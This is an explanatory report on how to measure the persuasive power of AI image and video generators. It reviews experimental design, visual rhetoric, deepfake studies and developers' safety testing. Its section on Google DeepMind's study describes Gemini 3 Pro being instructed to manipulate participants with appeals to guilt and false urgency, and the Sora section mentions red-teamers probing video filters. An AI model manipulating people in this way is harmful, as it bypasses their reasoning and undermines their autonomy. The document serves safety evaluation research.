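# Measuring the persuasive power of AI image and video generators

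## What counts as a persuasive effect

AI image and video generators are models that produce pictures, film clips or speech from instructions. Studies of their persuasive power need to measure the persuasive effect, which is the difference in belief, attitude or behaviour that exposure to a message causes, measured against a randomly assigned comparison group. AI developers and research institutes have mostly studied the persuasive effects of written arguments and chatbots, so anyone who wants to test a generated picture has to borrow methods from advertising research, psychology and the study of visual communication.

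### Persuasion and manipulation

Researchers use "persuasion" to cover more than giving reasons, which is what the word suggests in everyday speech. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of its own Gemini 3 Pro model, defines persuasion as any influence meant to change a person's belief or behaviour. Rational persuasion offers evidence and succeeds only if the evidence survives the target's scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses the target's reasoning, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Deception, which means deliberately causing a false belief, is one form of manipulation.

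A persuasive effect alone does not show whether manipulation produced it. Akbulut and colleagues therefore measured how often the model used manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency, separately from how much participants changed. The frequency of the cues did not consistently predict the change. A tester who cares about manipulation has to examine the particular image, video or text that participants see as well as their response to it.

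Looking at an image file is not enough to tell whether the picture misrepresents the facts, because that depends partly on what viewers take it to be. A photorealistic image of a flood that never happened misrepresents the facts if viewers take it for a news photograph, but probably does not if they take it for an illustration.

### The average treatment effect

Suppose a town council proposes a levy to pay for flood defences, and a campaign group generates a picture of a local street under water. A researcher recruits 1,000 residents, asks each of them to rate their support for the levy from 0 to 100, and lets chance decide who sees the picture. The 500 residents who see it move from an average of 50 to an average of 56. The other 500, the control group, see an unrelated picture and move from 50 to 52. The effect is

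(56 − 50) − (52 − 50) = 4 points.

The control group's answers may have changed because a question about flooding can set people thinking about flooding, or because it rained that week. Pechmann and Andrews (2010), in *copy test methods to pretest advertisements*, recommend control groups to help rule out the effect of merely asking, and the effect of other campaigns that the question brings to mind. Before-and-after comparisons also have problems when the two questions come close together, since some people deliberately repeat their first answer, and others react against the test and report a change in the opposite direction.

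Random assignment justifies the subtraction. Because only chance decides who joins which group, the groups are similar on average in age, politics and everything else, including traits nobody measured. Each resident *i* has two possible final scores, Y<sub>i</sub>(1) after seeing the picture and Y<sub>i</sub>(0) without it. The picture's effect on that resident is Y<sub>i</sub>(1) − Y<sub>i</sub>(0), which nobody can observe because only one of the two scores ever occurs. However, the control group's average can be used to estimate the average score the exposed group would have had without the picture. The difference between the two groups' averages therefore estimates the mean of all the individual effects, called the average treatment effect.

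If each group has 500 people and final scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of effects compatible with the data) on a 4-point difference in final scores runs from about 0.9 to 7.1. With 100 people in each group, it runs from −2.9 to 10.9, and the researcher cannot rule out that the picture had no effect. The average also doesn't show how the effect is distributed. Four points could mean that everybody moved slightly, or that one resident in ten moved by forty.

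Some studies report a raw before-and-after change. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed Americans policy arguments that OpenAI's GPT-4o had written in June 2024, and support for the policies rose by 9.74 points on a 0–100 scale. Every participant read an argument, so that figure includes any change a control group would also have shown. It is therefore not an average treatment effect and is not comparable to one. The design is sound for the study's main question, whether naming an AI as author weakens a message, because the researchers randomised the labels.

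The measured effect also depends on what the control group sees. In the Google DeepMind study, control participants read static cards that already leaned towards one side, so the results show how much more the chatbot persuaded people than one-sided reading material did.

### From attention to behaviour

The flood test measured an attitude, support for the levy. It could have measured whether residents looked at the picture (attention), whether they could describe it the next day (memory), whether they now thought a flood likely (belief), whether they planned to vote for the levy (intention) or whether they did vote for it (behaviour). Advertising researchers have long arranged such outcomes as a series of steps. Barry's *The Development of the Hierarchy of Effects* traces dozens of versions. The best known, which Robert Lavidge and Gary Steiner published in 1961, lists awareness, knowledge,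 liking, preference, conviction and purchase. William McGuire's 1969 version lists presentation, attention, comprehension, yielding, retention and behaviour.

If people must climb the ladder one rung at a time, and 60% of those on each rung go on to the next, only about 8% of those who paid attention end up acting. A picture could therefore attract a lot of attention and still lead almost no one to act.

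People probably don't climb the steps in order, though. Barry describes a 1966 review in which Palda found little evidence that awareness has to change before a purchase rather than after it. Palda also noted that most studies of cognition showed no relationship to changes in attitude or behaviour. Lavidge and Steiner themselves accepted that people could move up several steps at once, and Richard Vaughn's 1980 model allowed feeling or action to come first. So a low score on one step does not prove failure on a higher one either. For example, a resident may favour the levy because of the flooded street even after forgetting it entirely.

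Researchers have studied the gap between intention and behaviour the most. *Understanding the intention-behavior gap* reports that intentions explain 18 to 23% of the variance in behaviour, and that medium-to-large changes in intention go with only small-to-medium changes in behaviour. Feelings can also change without a matching change in behaviour. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) describes an experiment in which American parents read AI-written messages about climate change, framed as letters from the future. The letters increased empathic engagement, but there was no consistent evidence that they changed behaviour.

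*Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* compared effect sizes from 317 studies and found that the relative effectiveness of messages was very similar whether researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. Effects may still shrink between attitudes and behaviour, as long as their order stays the same. A campaign could then use attitudes to choose between two pictures, but a researcher could not use them to estimate how many people will act. It is less certain that the order holds for AI persuasion. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found no correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on behaviour across versions of a persuasive chatbot.

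### Convincing, believable, effective

A message's perceived persuasiveness is how convincing people say it is. This is easier to measure than whether the message changed them. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a meta-analysis, found a correlation of .41 between such ratings and attitudes, and concluded that the ratings are useful for developing campaigns.

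That conclusion does not follow so easily, because the correlation is across people, and a tester usually wants to compare messages. For example, three people might see picture A, rate how convincing it is as 4, 6 and 8 out of 10, and then score 45, 55 and 65 on the attitude scale. Three others see picture B, rate it 3, 5 and 7, and score 50, 60 and 70. Across all six people the correlation is .83. Yet A has the higher average rating (6 against 5) and B has the higher average attitude score (60 against 55). If the viewers were randomly assigned, B is the more persuasive picture on these figures, and a tester who relied on the ratings would choose the wrong one. A correlation like this can arise because people who already agree with a message tend to find it convincing. Gallegos and colleagues likewise cite earlier research in which ratings of the quality of political content did not necessarily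 match its persuasiveness.

Believability is also distinct from persuasiveness. In MIT News' *Is watching believing?*, MIT researcher David Rand gives the example of stain remover advertisements. A viewer may believe that the stain really came out in the wash and still not want to buy the product. Rand's group tested this distinction with human-made clips, which participants either watched or read as a transcript. In *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues found that video's advantage over text was much smaller for persuasion than for belief that the events had happened. MIT News puts the persuasion advantage at one-third the size.

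A video can also influence people who do not believe it. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, report an experiment from November 2022 with a face-swapped video of a fictional local official who admits taking a bribe. One group was warned beforehand that the video was a deepfake, a fabricated recording of something the person never said or did. A control group watched a version in which slot-machine noise covered the incriminating words. Both groups rated the official's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty). The warned viewers averaged 0.87 and the control group −0.40. The 52 of 75 warned viewers who said they thought the video was fake also averaged 0.87.

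The result for those 52 is weaker evidence than the main comparison, because their own answers, rather than random assignment, put them in the subgroup. The official was also fictional, so participants may have treated the confession as part of the story they had to judge. But *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review of earlier experiments, also describes deepfakes that damaged attitudes towards the politicians they depicted even when viewers did not rate the video as credible. A tester who asks only whether viewers believed such a video would record it as harmless.

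### How a picture differs from an argument

A written argument contains an explicit claim that researchers can turn directly into a survey question. For example, they can test the effect of "The levy will save the town money" by asking people whether the levy will save the town money. A picture of a flooded street contains no explicit claim, so researchers can't derive a question from it as directly.

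The communication scholar Paul Messaris has worked on this difference for decades. His *What's Visual about "Visual Rhetoric"?* starts from the media theorist Sol Worth's distinction that language has a syntax for making claims about reality and images do not. *Syntactic Indeterminacy*, a LibreTexts textbook page on Messaris's idea, gives the example of a picture of smiling people at an amusement park. Most viewers connect the happiness with the place, though nothing in the picture states that the place causes it.

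Messaris thinks that leaving a claim unstated may be one of the strengths of pictures, because the claim is then deniable and meets less resistance. An advertisement against Barack Obama in the 2008 campaign set images of him beside images of Paris Hilton and Britney Spears. The words said that Obama was an even bigger star but not ready to lead. Messaris suspects that the pictures invited a less flattering comparison, which nobody had to defend because nobody had stated it. *Is bad news on TV tickers good news?* provides some experimental support. Images added to a video changed viewers' judgement of a politician, while lines of text on the screen had very little effect. The paper's explanation is that indirect claims provoke less resistance, but this remains a conjecture, and the experiment did not support most of the paper's more specific predictions.

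Barceló Aspeitia, in *Words and Images in Argumentation*, does not draw so sharp a line between pictures and words, and argues that both convey premises and conclusions by drawing on context, so a picture can take part in an argument much as a sentence can. Messaris takes a similar view, attributing the properties of images to changing conventions rather than a fixed essence. The dispute makes little difference to testers, because on either account the claim a picture conveys depends on what viewers bring to it and what appears next to it. *The persuasive effects of verbal anchoring and visual complexity* describes how a caption anchors an image's meaning and guides the reader to the preferred conclusion. A test of a captioned picture therefore measures the effect of the picture and caption together.

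Pictures can also pass for evidence, a role that *Visual persuasion* (Messaris, 1997) treats separately. Messaris's later essay discusses the published photograph of the mutilated body of Emmett Till, a victim of racist violence in the American South. Black readers elsewhere in the country had heard accounts of such violence, and the photograph made them witnesses to it. Their trust in *Jet*, the magazine that first printed it, contributed to this effect. A generated image can look like a photograph even though no camera took it, and readers' trust in an outlet that prints it adds to its effect in the same way.

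Oratory and pictures can both stir emotion. Messaris claims that pictures have extra ways of doing so, but not that they always move people more. A grieving face looking out of the frame can make the viewer feel grief too, a response with a basis in neurobiology, and perspective can make the viewer feel present in the scene. Neither response needs reasoning to trigger it. Whether the feeling then changes an attitude is a separate question, and the letters from the future are a reason not to assume that it leads to action.

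### Asking viewers what they inferred

Viewers do not all draw the same conclusion from a picture. One resident may look at the flooded street and decide that the town needs defences, while another may decide that the council has neglected the drains and should get no more money. Testers who ask only about the risk of flooding will miss the second reaction, and asking only about the levy may show no effect because the two reactions cancel out. Testers therefore need to find out what people take from the picture before choosing the attitude questions.

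Experts cannot safely guess how an image affects its viewers. Messaris criticises a scholar who was sure that an old photograph of immigrant cigar-makers in New York had served to defend middle-class family ideals, and asks how anyone would know. Messaris is more convinced by a study of the letters that readers sent to *McClure's* magazine after it printed an early portrait of Abraham Lincoln in 1895. The readers inferred Lincoln's character from his face because they already believed, as many people did at the time, that faces reveal character.

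The US Federal Trade Commission judges an advertisement by its net impression, which includes what it implies as well as what it states. *Advertising Research Issues From FTC Versus Stouffer Foods Corporation* (Andrews and Maronick, 1995) describes a case about frozen meals advertised as having less than one gram of sodium. Stouffer argued that its campaign claimed only that the meals had reduced sodium. When researchers asked people open-ended questions about what the advertisements conveyed, 5 to 14% said the meals had less sodium, while 43 to 60% said they were low in sodium.

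In the version of the Commission's interviews that Pechmann and Andrews set out, the interviewer first asks what the advertisement says or suggests, then asks "anything else?". Narrower questions come next, and questions with fixed answers, including "don't know", come last. Other participants see a control advertisement without the disputed claim. The researcher subtracts their answers because some people will agree with almost any claim they are asked about.

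With small changes, the same procedure works for a generated picture. Viewers describe in their own words what it suggests about the people, the place or the policy, and two raters independently sort the answers. Researchers then turn the inferences that appear more often than in the control group into attitude questions. It seems wise to use a separate sample for this, because people who have just described a picture's message may respond to it differently from people who only glanced at it.

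Open-ended answers can also reveal unclear questions. Clark and Lewandowsky asked viewers of the bribery video whether it showed "what actually happened", to find out whether they thought the recording had been manipulated. Some replied that most of the sound was bleeped out. Others pointed out that the video showed a man describing a bribe, not the bribe itself. The numerical scores had not revealed this confusion, and the researchers set that measure aside.

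## What AI developers test, and what they leave out

An AI developer could run an experiment like the one on the flood levy before releasing an image or video generator. OpenAI ran similar experiments on text and synthetic speech in 2024, and Google DeepMind published larger ones on chat in 2026. OpenAI has reported how well the filters on its video generators block forbidden videos, but not how the permitted videos affect viewers.

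### Text and voice in GPT-4o

GPT-4o could produce text, speech and images, but OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, a safety report from August 2024, covers the persuasiveness of only the text and speech. Persuasion was then one of four risks that OpenAI tracked under its Preparedness Framework, its rules for deciding whether a model is safe to release. If a model scored "high" on any of them, OpenAI could not release it until safeguards lowered the score to "medium". OpenAI fixed the thresholds for persuasion before seeing the results, but the card's text does not give their values.

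OpenAI tested GPT-4o's text by comparing its articles and chatbots with articles by professional writers, measuring opinions on selected political topics. The AI material was no more persuasive overall, but it did better than the human articles in three of twelve comparisons. OpenAI rated the text's risk as marginally medium, which was enough to make GPT-4o's overall rating medium because a model's overall rating was the highest of its four scores. The three-out-of-twelve result is hard to interpret. If it only means that the AI had the higher average three times, that is fewer than the six or so expected if the two sources were equally persuasive. If it means that the AI did significantly better in three comparisons, that is more than chance would usually produce.

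To test voice, OpenAI measured the hypothetical party preferences of more than 3,800 people in US states without a close Senate race, presumably so that the experiment could not affect an election result. Some heard an audio clip voiced by GPT-4o or by a human, and others talked with GPT-4o or with another person. The AI clips shifted opinion 78% as much as the human clips, and the AI conversations shifted it 65% as much as the human ones. Uplift is the persuasive effect of generated content minus that of the best realistic alternative, so it was negative here. OpenAI rated the voice as low risk.

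These percentages are ratios, so they do not measure how far anyone's opinion moved, and 78% of a large shift would still be large. One week later, OpenAI measured an effect of 0.8% for AI conversations and −0.72% for AI clips, which suggests that little or nothing remained. Participants then heard clips supporting the opposite side, to undo any lasting influence.

The two ratings don't show that GPT-4o's speech was less persuasive than its text, because the tests measured different outcomes and used different comparisons. The text chatbot only had to beat an article, while the voice chatbot had to beat a live human who could answer back. OpenAI's outside testers had also worried that false information might be more persuasive when spoken, especially in an emotional tone. Testing this would have required some participants to read the same words that others heard, but OpenAI does not report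 such a group.

### Filters for Sora

In December 2024, OpenAI released Sora, a video generator that could make clips of up to 20 seconds. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) covered the same four risks and reported no evidence of significant danger from any of them except persuasion. OpenAI thought that videos could be used for impersonation, misinformation or social engineering, which means tricking people into handing over money or information.

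OpenAI responded by filtering requests and finished videos for misleading depictions of recognisable people and for deceptive election content. It also added metadata recording each file's origin and, by default, a visible watermark, although paying users could download videos without it. OpenAI reasoned that a video's persuasiveness may depend on whether viewers know it is generated. A developer could test this by randomly assigning labels, but the card reports no persuasion experiments on viewers. The deepfake of the official confessing to a bribe gives some reason to doubt that labels are enough, since viewers whom the researchers had warned still thought him much guiltier than the control group did.

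OpenAI did measure how well its filters worked. On about 500 synthetic prompts, the election filter caught 98.23% of violations, and 88.80% of the prompts it flagged were violations. Testers in nine countries also produced more than 15,000 videos and images while looking for ways around the safeguards. These figures help estimate how many forbidden videos get through, but they don't show whether those videos would change a viewer's mind.

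OpenAI also reports no persuasion experiment on viewers for Sora 2, which it released in September 2025 with greater realism and synchronised sound. The *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) includes a score of 95.52% for "violative political persuasion", which is the share of rule-breaking political videos that the safety system blocked. It does not measure how persuasive the videos were. To calculate the score, OpenAI collected prompts designed to elicit forbidden content, ran them through a version of the model built to comply, and checked which of the resulting videos its system stopped.

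An image can persuade people without breaking any rule. The generated image of a flooded street shows no real person and no crime, so it would probably pass filters like these. OpenAI gave an example of this problem in the first Sora card: a protest scene that is harmless in a film but becomes disinformation when someone presents it as current news. Even with a perfect filter, we would not know how the permitted content affects viewers. These two cards cover only one company's video models, and the later card is more than a year old, so other developers may have done more.

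### OpenAI drops persuasion as a tracked risk

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), published between the two Sora releases, removed persuasion from the framework. The company said it would instead address the risk through its Model Spec (a document on how its models should behave), restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

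Under the new rules in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks a risk most closely if it is plausible, measurable, severe and new, and if the harm would be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI counts harm as "severe" only if it kills or seriously injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself qualified. Persuasion is not among them, nor is it on OpenAI's list of risks that it considers worth researching although they do not yet qualify, such as nuclear and radiological threats.

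The GPT-4o experiments showed that persuasion can be measured, but it does not clearly meet some of the other conditions. Thousands of deaths are hard to trace to a change of opinion, and an effect that fades within a week does not seem irreversible. But a campaign that reaches voters the day before an election does not need a lasting effect.

Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected to the change, calling persuasion one of the best things about the original framework and something that similar frameworks at other companies lacked. OpenAI is still committed to measuring tracked risks whenever it deploys a model that the framework covers, but it no longer has that commitment for persuasion.

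Google DeepMind has moved in the opposite direction. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes a new, exploratory "critical capability level" for manipulation, the company's term for a threshold at which a model's ability could cause severe harm without added safeguards. The threshold concerns models that someone could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour "in direct human-AI interactions". That wording fits a chatbot or a live avatar but does not obviously cover a generated video that strangers come across in a news feed, so a threshold for visual content would need a broader definition.

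### Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini 3 Pro

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments on public policy, finance and health with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Participants first gave their view on a 0–100 scale. About a third then read one-sided information cards, while the others exchanged at least five rounds of messages with Gemini 3 Pro, which had hidden instructions to promote one option. The researchers also instructed the model to use manipulative tactics with half of the people it talked to ("explicit steering") and not to invent misinformation or deceive when talking to the other half.

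The researchers then gave participants a chance to act on their views. In the policy experiments, people could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus ($3 in the US) to a group that shared their position. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary $1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one, and decided whether to stake a further $1 bonus on their choice. In the health experiments, they could give up some of their bonus for a trial of a food supplement. The groups, funds and supplements were fictitious, but participants did not know that when they chose.

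The study reports its results as odds ratios. In finance, for example, 435 people who read the cards had initially preferred the other fund, and 153 of them switched to the one the cards favoured, which gives odds of 153 to 282, or 0.54. Among those who talked to the explicitly steered model, 327 switched and 175 did not, which gives odds of 1.87. Dividing the second odds by the first gives an odds ratio of 3.44. A ratio of 1 would mean the chatbot did no better than the cards.

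| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched sides | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79* |
| Strengthened an existing view | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04* / 0.73 |
| Signed a petition or asked for advice | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20* / 1.16* | 1.07* / 1.05* |
| Committed money | 1.25* / 1.25* | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16* / 1.02* |

*Odds ratios compared with information cards. The number before each slash is for explicit steering, the number after it for the model without instructions to manipulate. An asterisk marks a 95% confidence interval that includes 1.*

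The chatbot changed participants' beliefs more reliably than it changed what they did with their money. On public policy, explicit steering roughly doubled the odds that participants switched sides. The share who donated rose from 12% to 15%, but that increase could be due to chance. In finance, the chatbot raised the share who staked their bonus from 52% to 62%.

In health, the model without instructions to manipulate strengthened people's existing preferences less often than the cards did. One possible reason is that the health cards, which imitated customer reviews, were unusually convincing. Another is that participants found the chatbot more repetitive and less helpful on health than on the other topics. If the cards are the reason, the chatbot's result was low partly because it was compared with something unusually persuasive. Tests of pictures have the same problem, because almost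 any picture will look persuasive beside a poor enough alternative.

Manipulative tactics appeared in 30.3% of the model's policy messages with explicit steering and in 8.8% without it. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief. This correlation may not be causal, since the model may have appealed to fear when a participant was already resisting. Still, it is a reason not to assume that the most frightening picture will be the most persuasive.

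Results in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, whereas most comparisons between the UK and the US showed no significant difference. Indian participants were more likely to commit themselves or their money on health and policy, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. But these comparisons pool everyone in a country, including those who only read the cards, so they don't show whether the chatbot was more or less persuasive in India. The materials also differed, since the researchers chose policies and funds to suit each country. To separate a cultural difference in persuasion from a general willingness to sign or donate, researchers would need to compare the chatbot with the cards within each country.

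Akbulut and colleagues studied only text. They also left out the use of AI to produce manipulative content for other people's campaigns, which is how most persuasive pictures and videos would reach an audience. In March 2026, King announced that Google DeepMind would next study "audio, video, and image inputs". "Inputs" normally means what a model receives, such as a user's voice or photograph. Research on inputs could show whether a chatbot persuades better when it can see the user, but it would not measure the effect of a picture that the model generates.

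Akbulut and colleagues read both the EU's AI Act and its voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI as defining harmful manipulation mainly by harmful outcomes. The Act prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where they cause significant harm or are likely to. Such a definition could apply to a video as easily as to a chat, but it is difficult to test directly because researchers cannot ethically cause significant harm to their participants. The Google DeepMind team tested for small losses instead, such as giving up a bonus for a supplement.

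### Chatbots against expert persuaders

The strongest evidence on text comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study by the UK AI Security Institute and academic researchers, first released in June 2026. It analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The persuaders were either AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, or humans, including 56 elite debaters. Participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100 before and after a typed conversation. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

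The AI models moved people by about 13 points, compared with 8.3 for the debaters, 6.9 for professional canvassers and 4.7 for members of the public. In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, while the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. OpenAI's 2024 finding that GPT-4o's text was no more persuasive than professional writing is therefore a poor guide to current chatbots. Its finding that GPT-4o's voice was less persuasive than a human's may be just as outdated.

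Most of the effect on attitudes had faded when the researchers contacted participants 5 to 10 months later. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was not statistically detectable.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it delivers. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to the length and speed of human replies, the number of checkable factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI did no better than debaters with extra coaching. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

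This makes it risky to extend the result to pictures. An image of a flooded street makes no explicit claims, so if it persuades people, it must do so in another way. A talking avatar can make claims, but only at the speed of speech. At 150 words a minute, the AI's average reply would take about two minutes to say aloud, so an avatar might lose part of the chatbot's advantage.

### Reasons for the focus on text

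Independent researchers have concentrated on text too. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists seven representative experiments on AI influence, all of which used written messages, chat or writing suggestions. It discusses generated images and voices mostly in a separate chapter on fakes and crime, which focuses mainly on whether people can recognise them. In one study cited there, warning labels raised the share of AI-generated videos that people identified from 10.7% to 21.6%. People may recognise a fake and still be influenced by it, so results like this cannot replace a persuasion test.

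Cost and speed may explain why AI developers run fewer experiments on people, but not why they focus on text. OpenAI said in 2025 that it was releasing improved models more often and needed automated evaluations that could keep up. Experiments on people are slower and more expensive, and that applies to text as well as images. Looking at a picture takes seconds, whereas the policy conversations in the debating study lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the researchers paid the canvassers £140 an hour.

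Text is easier to standardise, which seems a better explanation. Software can count the claims in a conversation or search it for appeals to guilt. In most of its safety tests of GPT-4o's speech, OpenAI scored only the words, which let it reuse existing text tests but ignored tone of voice. Even with text, the AI judge that Akbulut and colleagues used to find manipulative tactics was 94.8% accurate on clear examples but only 57.3% on a harder set. An appeal to guilt in a photograph of a child would probably be even harder to detect.

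Unlike a finished picture, a chatbot can also answer the objection that a particular listener raises, so it makes sense to look for the largest effects in chat. But researchers often test fixed articles too, so this does not explain why tests leave pictures out. One of the experiments that Bengio and colleagues list used a design that would also work for pictures. It tested static messages about policy issues on 25,982 people. The AI-written messages moved opinion by 9 points and the human-written ones by 8.

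Large effects also take far fewer participants to detect. If final scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, as in the flood example, a measured 13-point effect needs about 30 people per group for its 95% confidence interval to exclude zero, and a 1-point effect needs about 4,800. A picture with such a small effect could still matter more than a chatbot if it reaches more people. If 1,000 people complete a conversation and move by 13 points each, the total change is 13,000 points, while a picture that moves 100,000 viewers by one point each produces 100,000. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the number of people who see a message varies far more than its effect on each of them, and few people outside a paid study will spend 14 minutes being persuaded by a chatbot.

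## Choosing the comparison and sampling a generator's output

Suppose the group campaigning for the flood levy replaces its picture with a 30-second generated video, and residents who watch it end up 4 points more supportive than residents who don't. Whether this is evidence that the generator is persuasive depends on what the other residents saw instead and how the group chose the video. A generator produces a different clip each time, and the group may have thrown away thirty before it found one it liked.

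### Four comparisons

The simplest comparison is with people who get no message about the levy. They should still watch a placebo video of about the same length, because sitting through a video can bore people or make them drop out. Hewitt et al. (2024) analysed 146 survey experiments on American campaign advertisements in which the control group watched a public service announcement on a topic such as texting while driving or smoking. This comparison shows whether the generated video persuades people at all, but not whether AI contributed anything, since a leaflet might have persuaded them just as well.

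To find out what video adds, a researcher can compare a video with the same words as text. The claims, named source and length must match. *Let's Get Reel* (2026), an experiment on foreign policy attitudes, included an AI-generated video, a long text and a short one. The video outperformed the short text on nearly every measure but was statistically indistinguishable from the long one. Without the long text, the researchers might have attributed to the video format an effect that came from the amount of content. Viewing time is harder to match, because most people can read the words of a 30-second video in less than 30 seconds. The researcher can keep the text on the screen for the full 30 seconds, which makes reading less natural, or let people read at their own pace and record how long they take.

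A comparison with human-made video measures uplift. The two videos should have the same brief (audience, message and tone) and length, but different scripts. *AI Ads Are Good Enough — And That's the Problem* describes such a test by the market research company Ipsos and Syracuse University. For each of ten human-made advertisements, Google's Gemini inferred a brief that could have produced it and wrote a shot list for a new advertisement, which Sora 2 then turned into video. Uplift depends on the user's best realistic alternative. A national brand would otherwise hire an agency, while a lone propagandist might reuse old footage, so the same generated video could have negative uplift for the brand and positive uplift for the propagandist.

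Comparing a generator with an older one shows whether the technology is becoming more persuasive. Researchers need to show videos from both generators to newly randomised participants in the same weeks. They can't rely on a figure published last year, because the participants in that study had seen different news and were probably less familiar with generated video. Using identical prompts (the instructions a user gives the generator) isolates the change in the model, but may favour the older generator if someone refined the prompts on it. Alternatively, giving a skilled user the same number of hours with each generator shows how much more that user can achieve with the newer one. Old videos are worth archiving for these comparisons, since a company may withdraw the generator that made them.

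### Same words or best version

Readers and viewers get different content even when the script is matched. *Moral and Affective Film Set (MAAFS)*, which presents a collection of clips for research on moral judgement, points out that readers imagine the details a text leaves out, while a video supplies concrete ones. If the levy script mentions water reaching the windowsills, viewers all see the same house, while each reader pictures a different one.

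Matching the script can also hide the advantage of video. A video of a presenter reading the text aloud hardly uses the medium's strengths, whereas a film-maker would cut half the words and show the water the script describes. Finding no difference between the text and the presenter would therefore provide little evidence of how persuasive a good film could be.

Letting each side produce its best version creates a different problem. The film might show a ruined nursery that the text never mentions, and it might be the nursery, not the film, that changes people's minds. A researcher can separate the two with four versions of the message. Say they have the following effects compared with a placebo:

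| | Original script | Content of the free film |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 3 points | 5 points |
| Video | 3 points | 6 points |

The free film beats the original text by 3 points. A text describing the nursery also beats the original by 2 points, so 2 of the film's 3 points come from the new content and the remaining point comes from showing it on film. A campaign would care about the full 3 points because it can choose content that suits the medium, while a psychologist interested in modality would care about the 1 point. Separating content from medium this way is imperfect, because no description captures everything in a film.

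### Why one video cannot stand for a generator

Wells and Windschitl, in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation* (1999), discuss experiments that use one man and one woman to test whether men are more persuasive speakers. They argue that the functional sample size is one, however many people take part, because the result may reflect something peculiar to that man or that woman. They describe a similar problem in research on child witnesses, where some studies found children less credible than adults, some found no difference and others found children more credible. Most of these studies had filmed one child and one adult reading a script. When Wells and other colleagues filmed 42 witnesses of three ages, credibility varied far more within age groups than between them. A randomly chosen eight-year-old had roughly an even chance of seeming more credible than a randomly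 chosen adult.

Wells and Windschitl suggest naming the individual instead of the category, which makes the problem easier to notice. For example, "Clip 7 is more persuasive than clip 12" obviously doesn't support the claim that generated video is more persuasive than human-made video.

How much this matters depends on how widely the true effects of different videos vary. The standard deviation of these true effects is usually written τ (tau). Measured effects vary more than true ones because each measurement also includes noise from which people happened to take part. If the measured effects of many videos have a variance of 10, and noise accounts for 6 of that, the true effects have a variance of 4 and τ is 2 points. Hewitt et al. used a more elaborate version of this calculation on 617 video advertisements from the 2018 and 2020 American elections. For voting intention, τ was about 1.4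 points in 2018, 0.5 in the lesser races of 2020 and 0.3 in that year's presidential race. On average, τ was about half the mean effect, so an advertisement 50% better or worse than average was not unusual.

A generator's raw output may well be more uneven than advertisements that professionals have finished, so suppose τ is 2 points. A researcher shows k videos to n people, one video each, and averages the results. The variance of that average is

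τ²/k + σ²/n,

where σ is the standard deviation of individual people's answers. The control group adds another σ²/n when the researcher subtracts its average. Recruiting more people shrinks only the terms with n in them. With four videos, τ²/k is 4/4, which leaves a standard error of at least 1 point however many people take part. With forty it is 4/40, and the minimum falls to about 0.3.

| Number of videos | 500 people per group | 2,450 people per group | Unlimited people |
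|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 40 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

*Standard error, in points, of the difference between viewers and a control group, if τ is 2 and σ is 25.*

With only four videos, the researcher would have little better than an even chance of detecting a true average effect of 2 points, even with an unlimited number of participants. The chance is lower if the researcher has to estimate τ from the same four videos. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* makes the general point that a small set of stimuli limits the chance of detecting an effect, however many participants take part.

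If the alternative is a set of human-made videos, that set is also a sample and adds its own τ²/k to the variance. With ten videos on each side and a τ of 2 for both, the standard error cannot fall below about 0.9. Pairing the videos by topic helps because differences between topics then cancel out.

*Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) recommends analysing such experiments with mixed models, which estimate the variation among people and among stimuli together. An analysis that ignores the variation among stimuli makes results look more certain than they are and produces too many false positives. Hackenburg and colleagues used a mixed model in their study of expert persuaders, treating each persuader as one draw from a larger population.

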